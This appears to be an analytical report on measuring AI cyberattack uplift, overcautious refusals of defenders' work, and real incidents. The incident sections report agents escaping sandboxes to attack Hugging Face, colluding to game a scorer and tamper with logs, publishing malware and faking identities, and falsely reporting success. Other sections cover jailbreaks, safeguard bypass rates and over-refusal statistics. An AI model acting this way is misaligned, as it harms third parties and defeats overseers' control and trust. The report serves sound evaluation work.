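The most direct way to measure uplift is a randomised trial. Researchers recruit people with similar skills, assign them at random to work with or without the agent, give everyone the same tasks and time, and compare the results. Random assignment matters because people who choose to use an agent may differ in skill or determination from those who don't.

A brief search in December 2026 found no published randomised or controlled trial in which people attempted cyberattack tasks with and without AI. The search may have missed some, and developers or governments may have run trials they haven't published.

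The closest study the search found was *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a case study of one person who was new to hacking contests and used an AI agent. It compared the novice's results with those of other contestants in a national competition, who had no such agent. The researchers suggest that the agent let the novice work at a strategic level early on. But the novice was a skilled IT professional, and there is no way to know how they would have done without the agent.

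*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table comparing several biology and chemistry trials, whose results vary a lot. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) In one study of 57 novices working at computers, access to models raised accuracy by a factor of about 4.2. In another, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory, and access to models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on the main outcome but gave a modest benefit on intermediate steps.

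Those two studies used different tasks and measures, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a model can help people much more with answering questions than with carrying out the work. Cybersecurity may be different, because an agent can run the commands itself, whereas a language model can't do physical laboratory work. The laboratory result is therefore weak evidence that cyber uplift is small, and the cyber trial would have to be run to find out.

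Suppose 20% of participants complete the task without the agent and 40% complete it with the agent. Such a trial would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. It would need fewer people to detect a larger difference.

The choice of groups also determines what the trial can show. A comparison with people who have no AI has little relevance now that free models are widely available. A more useful design would give one group an older or freely downloadable model, a second group the new model without its safeguards, and a third group the new model as released to the public. The difference between the first two groups would show how much capability the new model could add. Comparing the third group with the first would show how much of that capability attackers can still get despite the safeguards, which a refusal rate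 can't measure.

Cyber trials have some practical advantages. Nobody has to handle a pathogen, the targets can be simulated, and a program can check the results. However, a trial of novices would teach some of them to attack computers, and the volunteers are unlikely to resemble criminals. Models also improve so quickly that a trial which takes a year to run and publish may describe a model that few people still use.

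### From capability to harm

Even an accurate measurement of uplift on a task wouldn't show how much damage attackers would do with it. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue that researchers focus too much on what models can do and too little on whether attackers would adopt them and what the consequences would be. In their example, models used as assistants for cyber tasks usually complied, but their answers were only moderately accurate. Lukošiūtė and Swanda judged the risk moderate because the assistants offered limited practical advantage.

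That example dates from early 2025, when models mostly gave advice, so the findings on accuracy are weak evidence about agents that can now solve Zero Energy. The wider argument has held up better. An attacker who can get in with a stolen password has no reason to pay for a sophisticated exploit. Lukošiūtė and Swanda recommend modelling attackers' behaviour more realistically and including costs in evaluations. AISI's figure of $168 per run is a start, but a full comparison would also need the cost of doing the same job without the model.

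Google DeepMind addresses part of this problem in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025). Its researchers examined more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with a large set of incident records, to compile typical attack chains, the sequences of stages an attacker goes through from studying the target to achieving the goal. For each chain, they identify bottlenecks, the stages that are hardest for the attacker, and assess whether the abilities a model shows in tests would make those stages easier.

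Speeding up a bottleneck can save an attacker more time than eliminating a shorter stage. If an attack takes 100 hours, an agent that instantly completes a five-hour stage saves 5% of the work, while one that halves a 60-hour stage saves 30%. A benchmark of the shorter stage could therefore show large improvements that barely help the attacker.

Irregular's results for Astra contain a possible example. On its tests of separate skills, average success rose from 94% to 100% for attacks on simulated networks and from 85% to 100% for finding and exploiting flaws, but only from 51% to 52% for evasion, which means avoiding detection. If an attack needed one success of each kind, and the three were independent, the chance of succeeding at all three would rise from about 41% to 52%. Any further improvement would have to come from evasion. Real attacks are more complicated, and an attacker on a poorly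 monitored network may not need to evade anything. But evasion may be the bottleneck on better-defended networks, and a range with no human defenders leaves it out.

DeepMind's approach depends on records of past attacker behaviour, which come from people using older models and include only the attempts that somebody noticed. If agents make a rare kind of attack easy, a collection of typical attack chains will be slow to include it. The approach also relies on expert judgement to convert a test score into the difficulty of an attack stage, and a trial with people could check that step.

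### Does Fable 5.1 add anything over Opus 4.8?

Anthropic based its conclusion that Fable 5.1 adds no cyber uplift over Opus 4.8 on tests in which the classifiers kept passing requests to the older model. Because the comparison is with another Anthropic model, Fable 5.1 could still give an attacker a lot of help. If Opus 4.8 gave novices 20 points of uplift over a search engine and Anthropic's conclusion were right, Fable 5.1 would give them the same 20 points. The argument would show only that releasing Fable 5.1 made things no worse as long as attackers could use Opus 4.8 anyway.

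It also assumes that attackers' requests get flagged as reliably as the test requests did. As a rough model,

gain over Opus 4.8 = q × (M − O),

where M is the success rate of the new model without safeguards, O is that of Opus 4.8, and q is the share of attempts in which the safeguards never step in. On the capability tests, q was close to zero. The difference in brackets is large, however. Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 98.0% of the Firefox runs and Opus 5 in 52.4%, and Anthropic found Opus 5 more capable at cyber tasks than Opus 4.8. The gap to Opus 4.8 is therefore probably more than 45 points. An attacker who got past the safeguards in one attempt out of ten would gain at least four or five points, and one with a reliable way around them would gain nearly the whole difference.

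The outside red-teaming suggests that q is small for complete attacks. But q varies from person to person, and skilled attackers, who are the most able to raise it, would also know how to use the result.

Anthropic permits searches of source code, so those requests normally don't trigger the fallback, and the new model answers them itself. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is better than Opus 4.8 at finding vulnerabilities, and Mythos 5.1 was about as good as Opus 5 at finding flaws in the OSS-Fuzz test. Fable 5.1 therefore probably offers some uplift over Opus 4.8 in finding flaws. The capability tests would not have shown this uplift because they all also require at least part of an exploit, which the classifiers are meant to block.

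This may matter less than it seems, because Opus 5 is also on general release and may search source code too. Fable 5.1 could still give attackers almost no extra help in finding flaws when compared with the best alternative rather than with Opus 4.8. Anthropic's conclusion would then be roughly right in practice, but because Opus 5 already offers similar help rather than because of the fallback.

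The argument would also need new evidence for each release. Fable 5.2 blocks far fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1, so users get more answers from the new model and fewer from Opus 4.8. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that, according to Anthropic, the underlying model has become better at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic's capability tests on Fable 5.1 can't show how much of that improvement reaches attackers.

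## Refusals that fall on defenders

Safeguards meant to stop attackers from using a model also block some people who defend computer systems. Defenders study malware, trace break-ins and test their own networks, so their requests often look like an attacker's. The most detailed measurement of how often models refuse defenders' requests covers models from 2024. For newer models, most figures come from Anthropic and count interventions by its classifiers, and the only evidence from real incidents is a few people's accounts.

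### A student defence competition

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues at Scale AI, 2026) analyses 2,390 requests to language models from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, a US contest in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. It treats every request as legitimate because the organisers had authorised the teams to defend the systems.

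| Requests | Counted as refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With attack vocabulary, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Without attack vocabulary | 11.2% |
| With a sign of authorisation | 21.8% |
| Without a sign of authorisation | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

System hardening means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

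Attack vocabulary nearly tripled the refusal rate but explains few of the refusals. The published rates imply that about 118 requests contained one of the 11 words on the researchers' list and the models refused about 36 of them. The other 255 or so refused requests contained none of these words.

Campbell and colleagues also tried to predict which requests the models would refuse. Predictions based only on the attack words and signs of authorisation scored 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on a numerical representation of each request's overall meaning scored 0.83. The researchers conclude that the models react to how close a request's meaning is to harmful content. If so, careful wording will help defenders only a little, because their requests will still be about attacks even if they avoid words like "exploit".

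Students who mentioned their authorisation got more refusals. Campbell and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. But people may also be more likely to mention permission when asking for something sensitive. To test this, the researchers used a language model to remove signs of authorisation from requests, and refusals on the same tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. However, they describe rewriting the requests that had been refused, and some of those might have succeeded on a second attempt without any changes. The researchers could have measured how many by resending the requests with their original wording.

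The highest reported refusal rate, 50%, is for requests with both attack vocabulary and a sign of authorisation, but it appears to be based on only about ten requests. The 43.8% rate for system hardening could also come from a small group, since seven refusals out of 16 would give that figure.

The method for counting refusals is another weakness. A program searched each reply for set phrases, including warnings that something was "potentially malicious" or "could be used for" some purpose. Good advice on hardening a server often contains warnings like these, which might be one reason this innocuous task had the highest refusal rate.

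Three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand and found refusals in 35% of them. The program found refusals in 50%, and it agreed with the researchers on 80% of the replies. These figures imply that 65 of the 100 replies the program flagged were real refusals and that it missed five refusals among the other 100.

Campbell and colleagues' conclusion that their reported rates are upper bounds doesn't follow. If the same error rates applied to all 2,390 replies, the program would have missed about as many refusals as it falsely counted, and the overall refusal rate would still be about 12%. The comparisons between tasks are less reliable, because the program probably made more mistakes on some subjects than on others. The sample can't have been a simple random one, since the program flagged half of it but only 12.2% of the full set.

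Some of the refusals might also have been reasonable. The paper's example of a wrongly refused request was for a tool that tries default passwords on every web application on a network. Under Anthropic's July list, attacks on passwords are high-risk activities that Fable 5's classifiers should block for general users.

The study used single chat messages and tested no agents. Campbell and colleagues infer that refusals would do more damage to autonomous defensive agents, which they say can't rephrase a request or try again, and that telling an agent it is authorised might make it refuse more. The first claim is too strong, because some runs in the agent tests described earlier continued after a refusal or a block. The methods section mentions comparing each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which might have shown whether refusals hurt the students' defence, but the paper reports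 no result.

### How often safeguards interrupt newer models

In Anthropic's recent models, trained refusal seems to hinder defenders less than the classifiers do. Without its classifiers, Mythos 5.1 helped with 98.4% of the permitted security prompts in the Claude Code test. Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. Accepting such claims too easily may be a larger worry for this model than treating them as suspicious.

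The classifiers interrupt work much more often. When Fable 5 launched in June, Anthropic said that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Digital Applied (2026), citing the model's system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, hit a safety refusal and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The two figures are compatible because the first covers everything users do, including short conversations about unrelated subjects, while Terminal-Bench consists of technical tasks that take an agent many steps. Some of the benchmark's tasks may also concern security directly.

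Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July, says the company expected Opus 5's cyber classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. It also says that Opus 4.8 stood in for either model when a classifier blocked it on Frontier-Bench, a software engineering benchmark, but doesn't say how often this happened.

In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told Claude Code users to expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than with Fable 5. The announcements for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 may count interventions differently, so they allow only a rough comparison. If they count the same way, users would see about 40 interventions with Fable 5.1 and 15 with Opus 5 for every 100 with Fable 5. Fable 5.1 would therefore interrupt users nearly three times as often as Opus 5, even though both models are allowed to search source code for flaws. Anthropic attributes the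 difference to the wider safety margin it chose for the more capable model.

The announcement of Fable 5.1 also describes the 60% reduction in two ways. Its summary says that the safeguards block 60% fewer false positives (harmless requests flagged by mistake). The detailed section says that there are 60% fewer interventions, partly because Anthropic now permits searches for software flaws. The old policy blocked those searches deliberately, so blocking them was not a classifier mistake. Users benefit either way, but the classifier's accuracy probably improved by less than the summary suggests.

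A test on harmless work can measure false positives more directly. Anthropic sampled cyber-related traffic from Opus 4.7 and 4.8, used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions, and measured how many each newer model's safeguards would block. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5 but more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. This is better evidence about everyday defensive work than a student competition, because the requests came from ordinary use. But the sample leaves out sessions that mix defence with penetration testing, and it can't include customers who had already left because of earlier blocks.

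Benchmark scores give some idea of how much these interruptions lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with looser safeguards. Chance and blocks on biology tasks might each account for some of this five-point gap. The gap also depends on Opus 4.8 being available to finish the blocked cybersecurity tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of agents that operate a computer, Anthropic scored Fable 5.1 zero on every task where a safeguard intervened.

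### Why a block costs an agent more

Someone using a chatbot usually notices a refusal at once, and may lose only a minute or two rewording the question, explaining what they are doing or looking up the answer elsewhere. An agent may refuse hours into a job, when nobody is watching.

Text the user didn't write can also trigger the block. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Opus 5's safeguards check everything the model reads, including files, search results and the output of connected tools. Any of these can cause a switch to Opus 4.8. This is a particular problem in defensive work, because evidence of an attack often contains the attacker's commands or malware.

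Suppose an administrator asks an agent to repair a compromised server overnight. The agent switches off a vulnerable login service and then reads the server's logs to find out what the intruder changed. The logs contain the intruder's commands, which trigger a classifier that blocks the agent's next step. Rewording the administrator's request may not help, because the commands are still in the agent's record and could trigger the classifier again. The repair stops while the administrator is asleep, with the login service off and its replacement not ready.

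What happens to a flagged request depends partly on the scaffold. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, also from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Code automatically rerouted flagged Fable 5 requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's API, which many businesses would use to build their own agents, returned a refusal unless the developer had enabled a fallback.

A fallback usually seems better than stopping, since the weaker model can often finish the job. But the user may not realise that the model changed. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in Claude Code the change was visible only in the logs, not in the answer. In the overnight repair, the administrator might trust a judgement about what the intruder changed without knowing it came from Opus 4.8.

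Campbell and colleagues warn that a blocked agent might leave a system exposed while reporting that the job is complete. Their study has no evidence of this, but in preliminary observations, Cartagena and Teixeira saw a few models report success on blocked tasks. A good scaffold could reduce the risk by alerting a person, saving the agent's progress and undoing half-finished changes. The harm from a block therefore depends a lot on how well the scaffold handles it, which a refusal rate doesn't measure.

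### Accounts from people responding to attacks

In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) writes from the perspective of Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm. The penalty is the time defenders lose when a safeguard meant for the general public blocks legitimate security work. During an attack, an analyst has to do the task by hand after each refusal.

Bianco's main example is Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, the company was investigating an intrusion into its own systems when its main cloud model refused a request for forensic analysis. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and Bianco says the switch delayed its response. Hugging Face could switch more easily than most organizations because running open models is part of its business. A hospital or a small manufacturer could have faced a longer delay.

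Bianco's account shows that a refusal can disrupt the response to a real incident, but not how often this happens. Bianco gives no figures for the length of the delay or the harm it caused. Anthropic lists incident response as benign, and that includes investigating an intrusion, so even a developer with strict safeguards would probably consider it a mistake to block ordinary forensic work.

Other accounts concern routine work. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian article on AI refusals in cybersecurity, cites Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group. Anley says it is almost impossible to confirm that a suspected flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it, because the flaw might be unreachable in practice or depend on a rare configuration. Researchers also need a controlled attack to check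 that a patch works. A policy that lets a model find flaws but not exploit them therefore leaves defenders to confirm the flaws and test the patches themselves.

According to the same article, some teams move to open models after a refusal. Paolo Stagno, technical director of Crowdfense, says that colleagues use cloud models mainly to reverse-engineer programs, but look for flaws and build exploits on local systems. However, the reason he gives is confidentiality, since an unknown flaw can be worth hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Some of this work would therefore stay on local machines even if developers eliminated mistaken refusals.

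Refusals may also be losing Anthropic business. Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Axios describes the interventions as a major source of criticism from developers.

People with bad experiences are more likely to complain, so these accounts can't show how often such refusals happen. Bianco recommends that security teams monitor how often their models refuse. If teams also recorded the task, the delay and whether a fallback completed the work, their records would provide much of the missing evidence. Someone would still need to check whether each refusal was a mistake.

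### Access for verified defenders

Developers have responded by loosening safeguards for users they have vetted. Anthropic runs the Cyber Verification Program, and OpenAI runs Trusted Access for Cyber. Members of either program get fewer automatic refusals, but InternetUA reports that the basic bans on clearly harmful activity still apply.

OpenAI's programme covers finding and assessing vulnerabilities, analysing malware, reverse engineering, building tools to detect attacks and checking patches. Riskier work, such as developing exploits under controlled conditions, requires a further level of approval. This range suggests that OpenAI recognises much of what practitioners say they need.

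Verification doesn't always give access to a developer's most capable model. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, existing members of its programme immediately got a version with fewer security restrictions. In September, the programme still offered only certain Opus and Sonnet models, and Anthropic said Mythos-class models would follow soon. Anthropic then offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. A verified team could therefore avoid many of the blocks, but often only by using a weaker model.

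Anthropic also offers the stronger model, Mythos 5.1, through a narrower product called Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests patches for people to review. This helps companies fix their own software without giving them open-ended access to the model. It wouldn't help a team much to investigate a live intrusion, because they can't know in advance what they will need to ask.

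Users complain that verified access is inconsistent. InternetUA reports that the same request can get a detailed answer one day, a shortened one the next and a complete refusal on another. There are several possible causes: language models' answers vary, developers update classifiers, and OpenAI trains its models to give partial help where a full answer would be unsafe. Whatever the cause, the inconsistency is a problem for teams that have built a model into their daily work and need to know what it will do.

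These complaints come without measurements, but they would be fairly easy to test. Someone could send the same set of legitimate tasks from verified and ordinary accounts, repeat them over several weeks and record the type of each response. Comparing the accounts would show how much verification helps, and the repetitions would show how consistent the models are.

Verification also has to happen before an emergency, because a company that discovers an intruder at midnight can't wait for a developer to review an application. Security teams therefore have good reason to apply early and to keep a tested fallback, as Bianco suggests. Small organisations are probably the least likely to do either.

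### Why developers accept false alarms

Any classifier that catches nearly all harmful requests will also block some harmless ones, because the two overlap. Suppose p is the probability that a request is harmful, H is the additional harm from answering a harmful request, and B is the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when

p × H > (1 − p) × B.

If H is 1,000 times as large as B, the developer should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. Almost all requests just above that threshold would be harmless, but blocking them would still be right on average. A high number of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that a safeguard is badly designed.

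Anthropic reasoned similarly when it made the safety margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch. It accepted that this would frustrate users so that it could make the model's other abilities widely available. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a technique that gets slightly past the classifier will often reach only the harmless requests in the margin rather than the dangerous ones beyond it.

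Campbell et al. and Bianco object that attackers can avoid these burdens by choosing models without such safeguards. This affects H, which depends on the model's uplift. If a freely available model gives the same help, H is close to zero and the block mostly hurts defenders. If the protected model is much better at building exploits than anything else an attacker can get, H could be very large. The objection is therefore strong for malware analysis but weak for the most advanced exploit development. It gets stronger as open models catch up.

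A jailbreak found by Amazon researchers led to export controls on Fable 5 in June. It made the model identify several software flaws and demonstrate how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier to block the technique, and acknowledged that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

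Attackers could already get the same help elsewhere, so withholding it from them did not by itself justify the new classifier's extra false alarms. But Anthropic also introduced the classifier as part of its response to the government's concerns, after export controls had led the company to suspend Fable 5 for everyone. For most users, more false alarms were presumably better than no access at all.

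The later reductions suggest that some of the false alarms were avoidable. Fable 5.1 interrupts users less than Fable 5 did, but Anthropic found the two about equally robust against its automated attacker. Part of the reduction came from permitting searches for flaws, but Anthropic also reports fewer blocks on secure coding, patching and incident response, which it had always meant to allow. Better classifiers can therefore block less defensive work without an obvious loss of protection, at least against the attacks in that test.

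## Misuse and out-of-scope actions seen in practice

Real incidents provide a different kind of evidence from tests, and they involve two kinds of failure. An agent can help a malicious user, or it can exceed its scope while doing a job its user was entitled to assign. OpenAI planned its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra around both. Refusal tests address only the first, because in the second the agent is usually right to accept the job and exceeds its scope later.

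### An espionage campaign that used Claude Code

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code to break into computer systems. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. It calls the group GTG-1002 and believes that the Chinese state sponsors it. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

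Human operators chose the targets, and Claude did most of the remaining work. It mapped networks, found and exploited flaws, collected credentials, moved between machines, and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. The operators approved major decisions, such as when to move from exploration to attack and which data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work.

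Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. It cites the pace and volume of requests but doesn't explain how it turned them into a percentage. The figure measures automation rather than uplift. A state-sponsored group could presumably have carried out some of these intrusions with its own staff, in which case Claude mainly saved labour and let the group attack more targets at once. Anthropic concludes that less experienced groups might now be able to mount attacks on this scale. The campaign is weak evidence for that, because its operators were well resourced and had built their own software to coordinate the agents.

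The operators presented the work as legitimate and split it into parts. Anthropic says the operators had to convince Claude to take part, which suggests some resistance, but doesn't say how many requests Claude refused. Outsiders therefore can't calculate a refusal rate for the campaign or tell whether refusals slowed it.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work or presenting public information as a critical discovery, so the operators had to check its results carefully. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is probably a smaller obstacle now, since both Astra models later solved AISI's Zero Energy range on their own.

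Anthropic eventually detected the campaign from its sustained activity, which at its peak had Claude performing several operations per second. Over the next ten days, Anthropic investigated the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it found them. Monitoring stopped the campaign after refusals had failed to, but by then the group had already broken into some organisations. This supports the recommendation by Linder and colleagues that developers assess a user's requests together.

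GTG-1002 was one of many groups Anthropic has tracked. Malpedia's catalogue entry on its campaign, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), also lists a September 2026 Anthropic report on misuse, tagged with 37 labels of the kind Anthropic gives to such groups. The labels alone don't show how many of these groups attacked computers rather than, for example, running scams.

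### The intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion, and the log of the attacker's actions contained more than 17,000 events. Hosted models blocked the company's forensic work during the investigation. Hugging Face did not know which model the attacker had used, but suggested it could have been either a jailbroken commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

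Both suggestions are consistent with a malicious user. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face. The agents had been attempting ExploitGym tasks in an isolated environment at OpenAI and broke out of it to look for the answers online. Misuse and out-of-scope actions can look the same to a victim, so a list of attacks compiled from victims' reports could easily mislabel out-of-scope actions as misuse.

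Most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI research model trained for persistence and for working with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and both models ran without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. By 13 July, the agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

Impossible tasks seem to have been an important cause at OpenAI, because they gave persistent agents a reason to look outside the test. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Impossible tasks also distort scores, as Seah and colleagues warned. Agents could also be more likely to join in when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning.

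Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes communicated between 7 and 13 July on a message board they had improvised on an internal service. Within four hours, they had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scorer accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. Testing each agent alone would not reveal this kind of cooperation.

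OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw message-board activity and internet access that the rules did not allow. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that stopping it was unnecessary. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July but resumed cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July. OpenAI did not detect the later activity until 19 July, when agents' behaviour in its own systems set off another alert. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised its models were responsible.

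In preliminary experiments at OpenAI after the intrusion, the standard instructions and scaffold for Codex reduced attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1% of their previous rate. A second model that reviews risky tool calls would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recorded run tested, but an agent in a recorded run can't respond to being blocked. The real agents found a new way out within days of OpenAI closing an earlier one, so a single block might not have stopped them.

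OpenAI's classifiers would also have flagged the authorised ExploitGym work, so they would have prevented the intrusion by preventing the test. Vetted security teams get looser classifiers, so they depend more on the agent staying within its scope.

### Unauthorised actions in other cyber tests

On 28 July, AISI noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems. AISI had been comparing two cyber ranges, with the developers' classifiers off and internet access deliberately on. It reviewed all 122 runs and found 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to support the attempt. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

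| Model | Runs | Runs with an unauthorised action | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These counts give a rate of 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol, but the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, and most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. The mistake doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents acted this way even when they had the information they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid using the internet this way or deceiving people.

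When AISI announced its findings on 4 August, a second testing organisation disclosed similar cases, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

Anthropic has found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. None of the prompts specified which systems were in scope.

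The models behaved quite differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was in scope, because it was reachable and shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the task with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.
- An internal research model stopped once it realised that it was on the real internet. In most reruns, it kept attacking.
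- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. In reruns, it stopped only when the evidence against this was unambiguous.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after it had tried to abort the task and found no way to do so.

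The Opus 4.6 incident shows that a search for refusals could wrongly mark a run as safe, because an agent whose scaffold gives it no way to stop may try to decline and then continue with the task.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that the internet was simulated. It later concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief, and that it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it was misled by the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three incidents.

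### Tests of staying within scope

A scope test checks whether an agent uses forbidden means to complete a permitted task. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one that OpenAI built after the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI took some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks and planted a second copy of the answer in a nearby service that the agent had no permission to attack. The first row of the table shows how often the models attacked that service, and the other rows come from related tests in the card. The first three rows show results at the highest reasoning effort, without OpenAI's production safeguards.

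| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked the unauthorised service | 55.4% | 0% |
| Looked for a way around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Retried or bypassed an action that a reviewing model had blocked | 5% | 0% |
| Followed unauthorised instructions on a simulated message board | 52% | 0% |
| Took a seriously misaligned action in simulated coding work at OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

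OpenAI's launch page gives 48% rather than 55.4% for Sol in the first test, probably because OpenAI used a different level of reasoning effort. Astra's zero is unlikely to be due to a lack of skill. OpenAI says getting the planted answer took about as much effort as some of the easier ExploitGym tasks, and Astra is much better than Sol at building exploits. But the test covers only two planted services, and the card doesn't list the number of runs.

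The last row is the closest to a rate for ordinary work. OpenAI gave both models the same 54,218 tasks from its employees' past coding sessions, and a monitor flagged serious actions in 34 cases for Astra and 73 for Sol. But Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials. These rates depend on what the monitor catches, and most of the work presumably had nothing to do with hacking.

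The card also reports less reassuring results from AISI, which gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where someone appeared to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs (12%), Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge, such as attacks on simulated open-source projects. When the instructions explicitly ruled out the internet, it did so in only 2 of 500. A clear statement of scope prevented most of the violations, at least in this setting. The prompts in the incidents at AISI and Anthropic contained no such statement.

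Astra asked the user for permission 81% of the time, but 27% of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some of those cases, its reasoning showed it had recognised the replies as automated. OpenAI doesn't specify which runs these percentages cover. Since 27% is more than twice the share of runs with malicious actions, it probably comes from a selected group of runs or includes milder actions. An evaluator who stopped grading as soon as the agent asked for permission would have counted the runs where it went ahead as safe.

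AISI also found that Astra attacked suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did, although Astra looked far safer than Sol in OpenAI's test. In OpenAI's test, the agent could attack a service close to its assigned target, while in AISI's it could devise a long scheme against people and projects elsewhere. A more capable model may be better at devising such schemes. Astra may also have learned to respect one kind of boundary better than another. A good score on one scope test is therefore weak evidence about boundaries the test doesn't cover.

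Astra often considered, correctly, that AISI's environment might be simulated. If Astra attacks only when it correctly recognizes a simulation, the test overstates the danger on the real internet. AISI is running further experiments to check. Anthropic had the same problem with its simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, but the two newer models acted only after stating that the environment was simulated. Such statements aren't very reassuring, because Mythos 5 had written the same thing while attacking real systems.

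### How often these failures happen

A well-documented incident proves that a failure can happen. Since July 2026, for example, there has been no reasonable doubt that an agent on an authorised test might attack an unrelated company. Incidents are much less useful for estimating how often such failures happen.

Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents involving six runs, or about 0.004%. AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or 8%. These rates don't show which agents were more dangerous, because AISI counted attempts, many of which failed, while Anthropic counted actual access to real systems. The tasks, the models and the thoroughness of the searches also differed.

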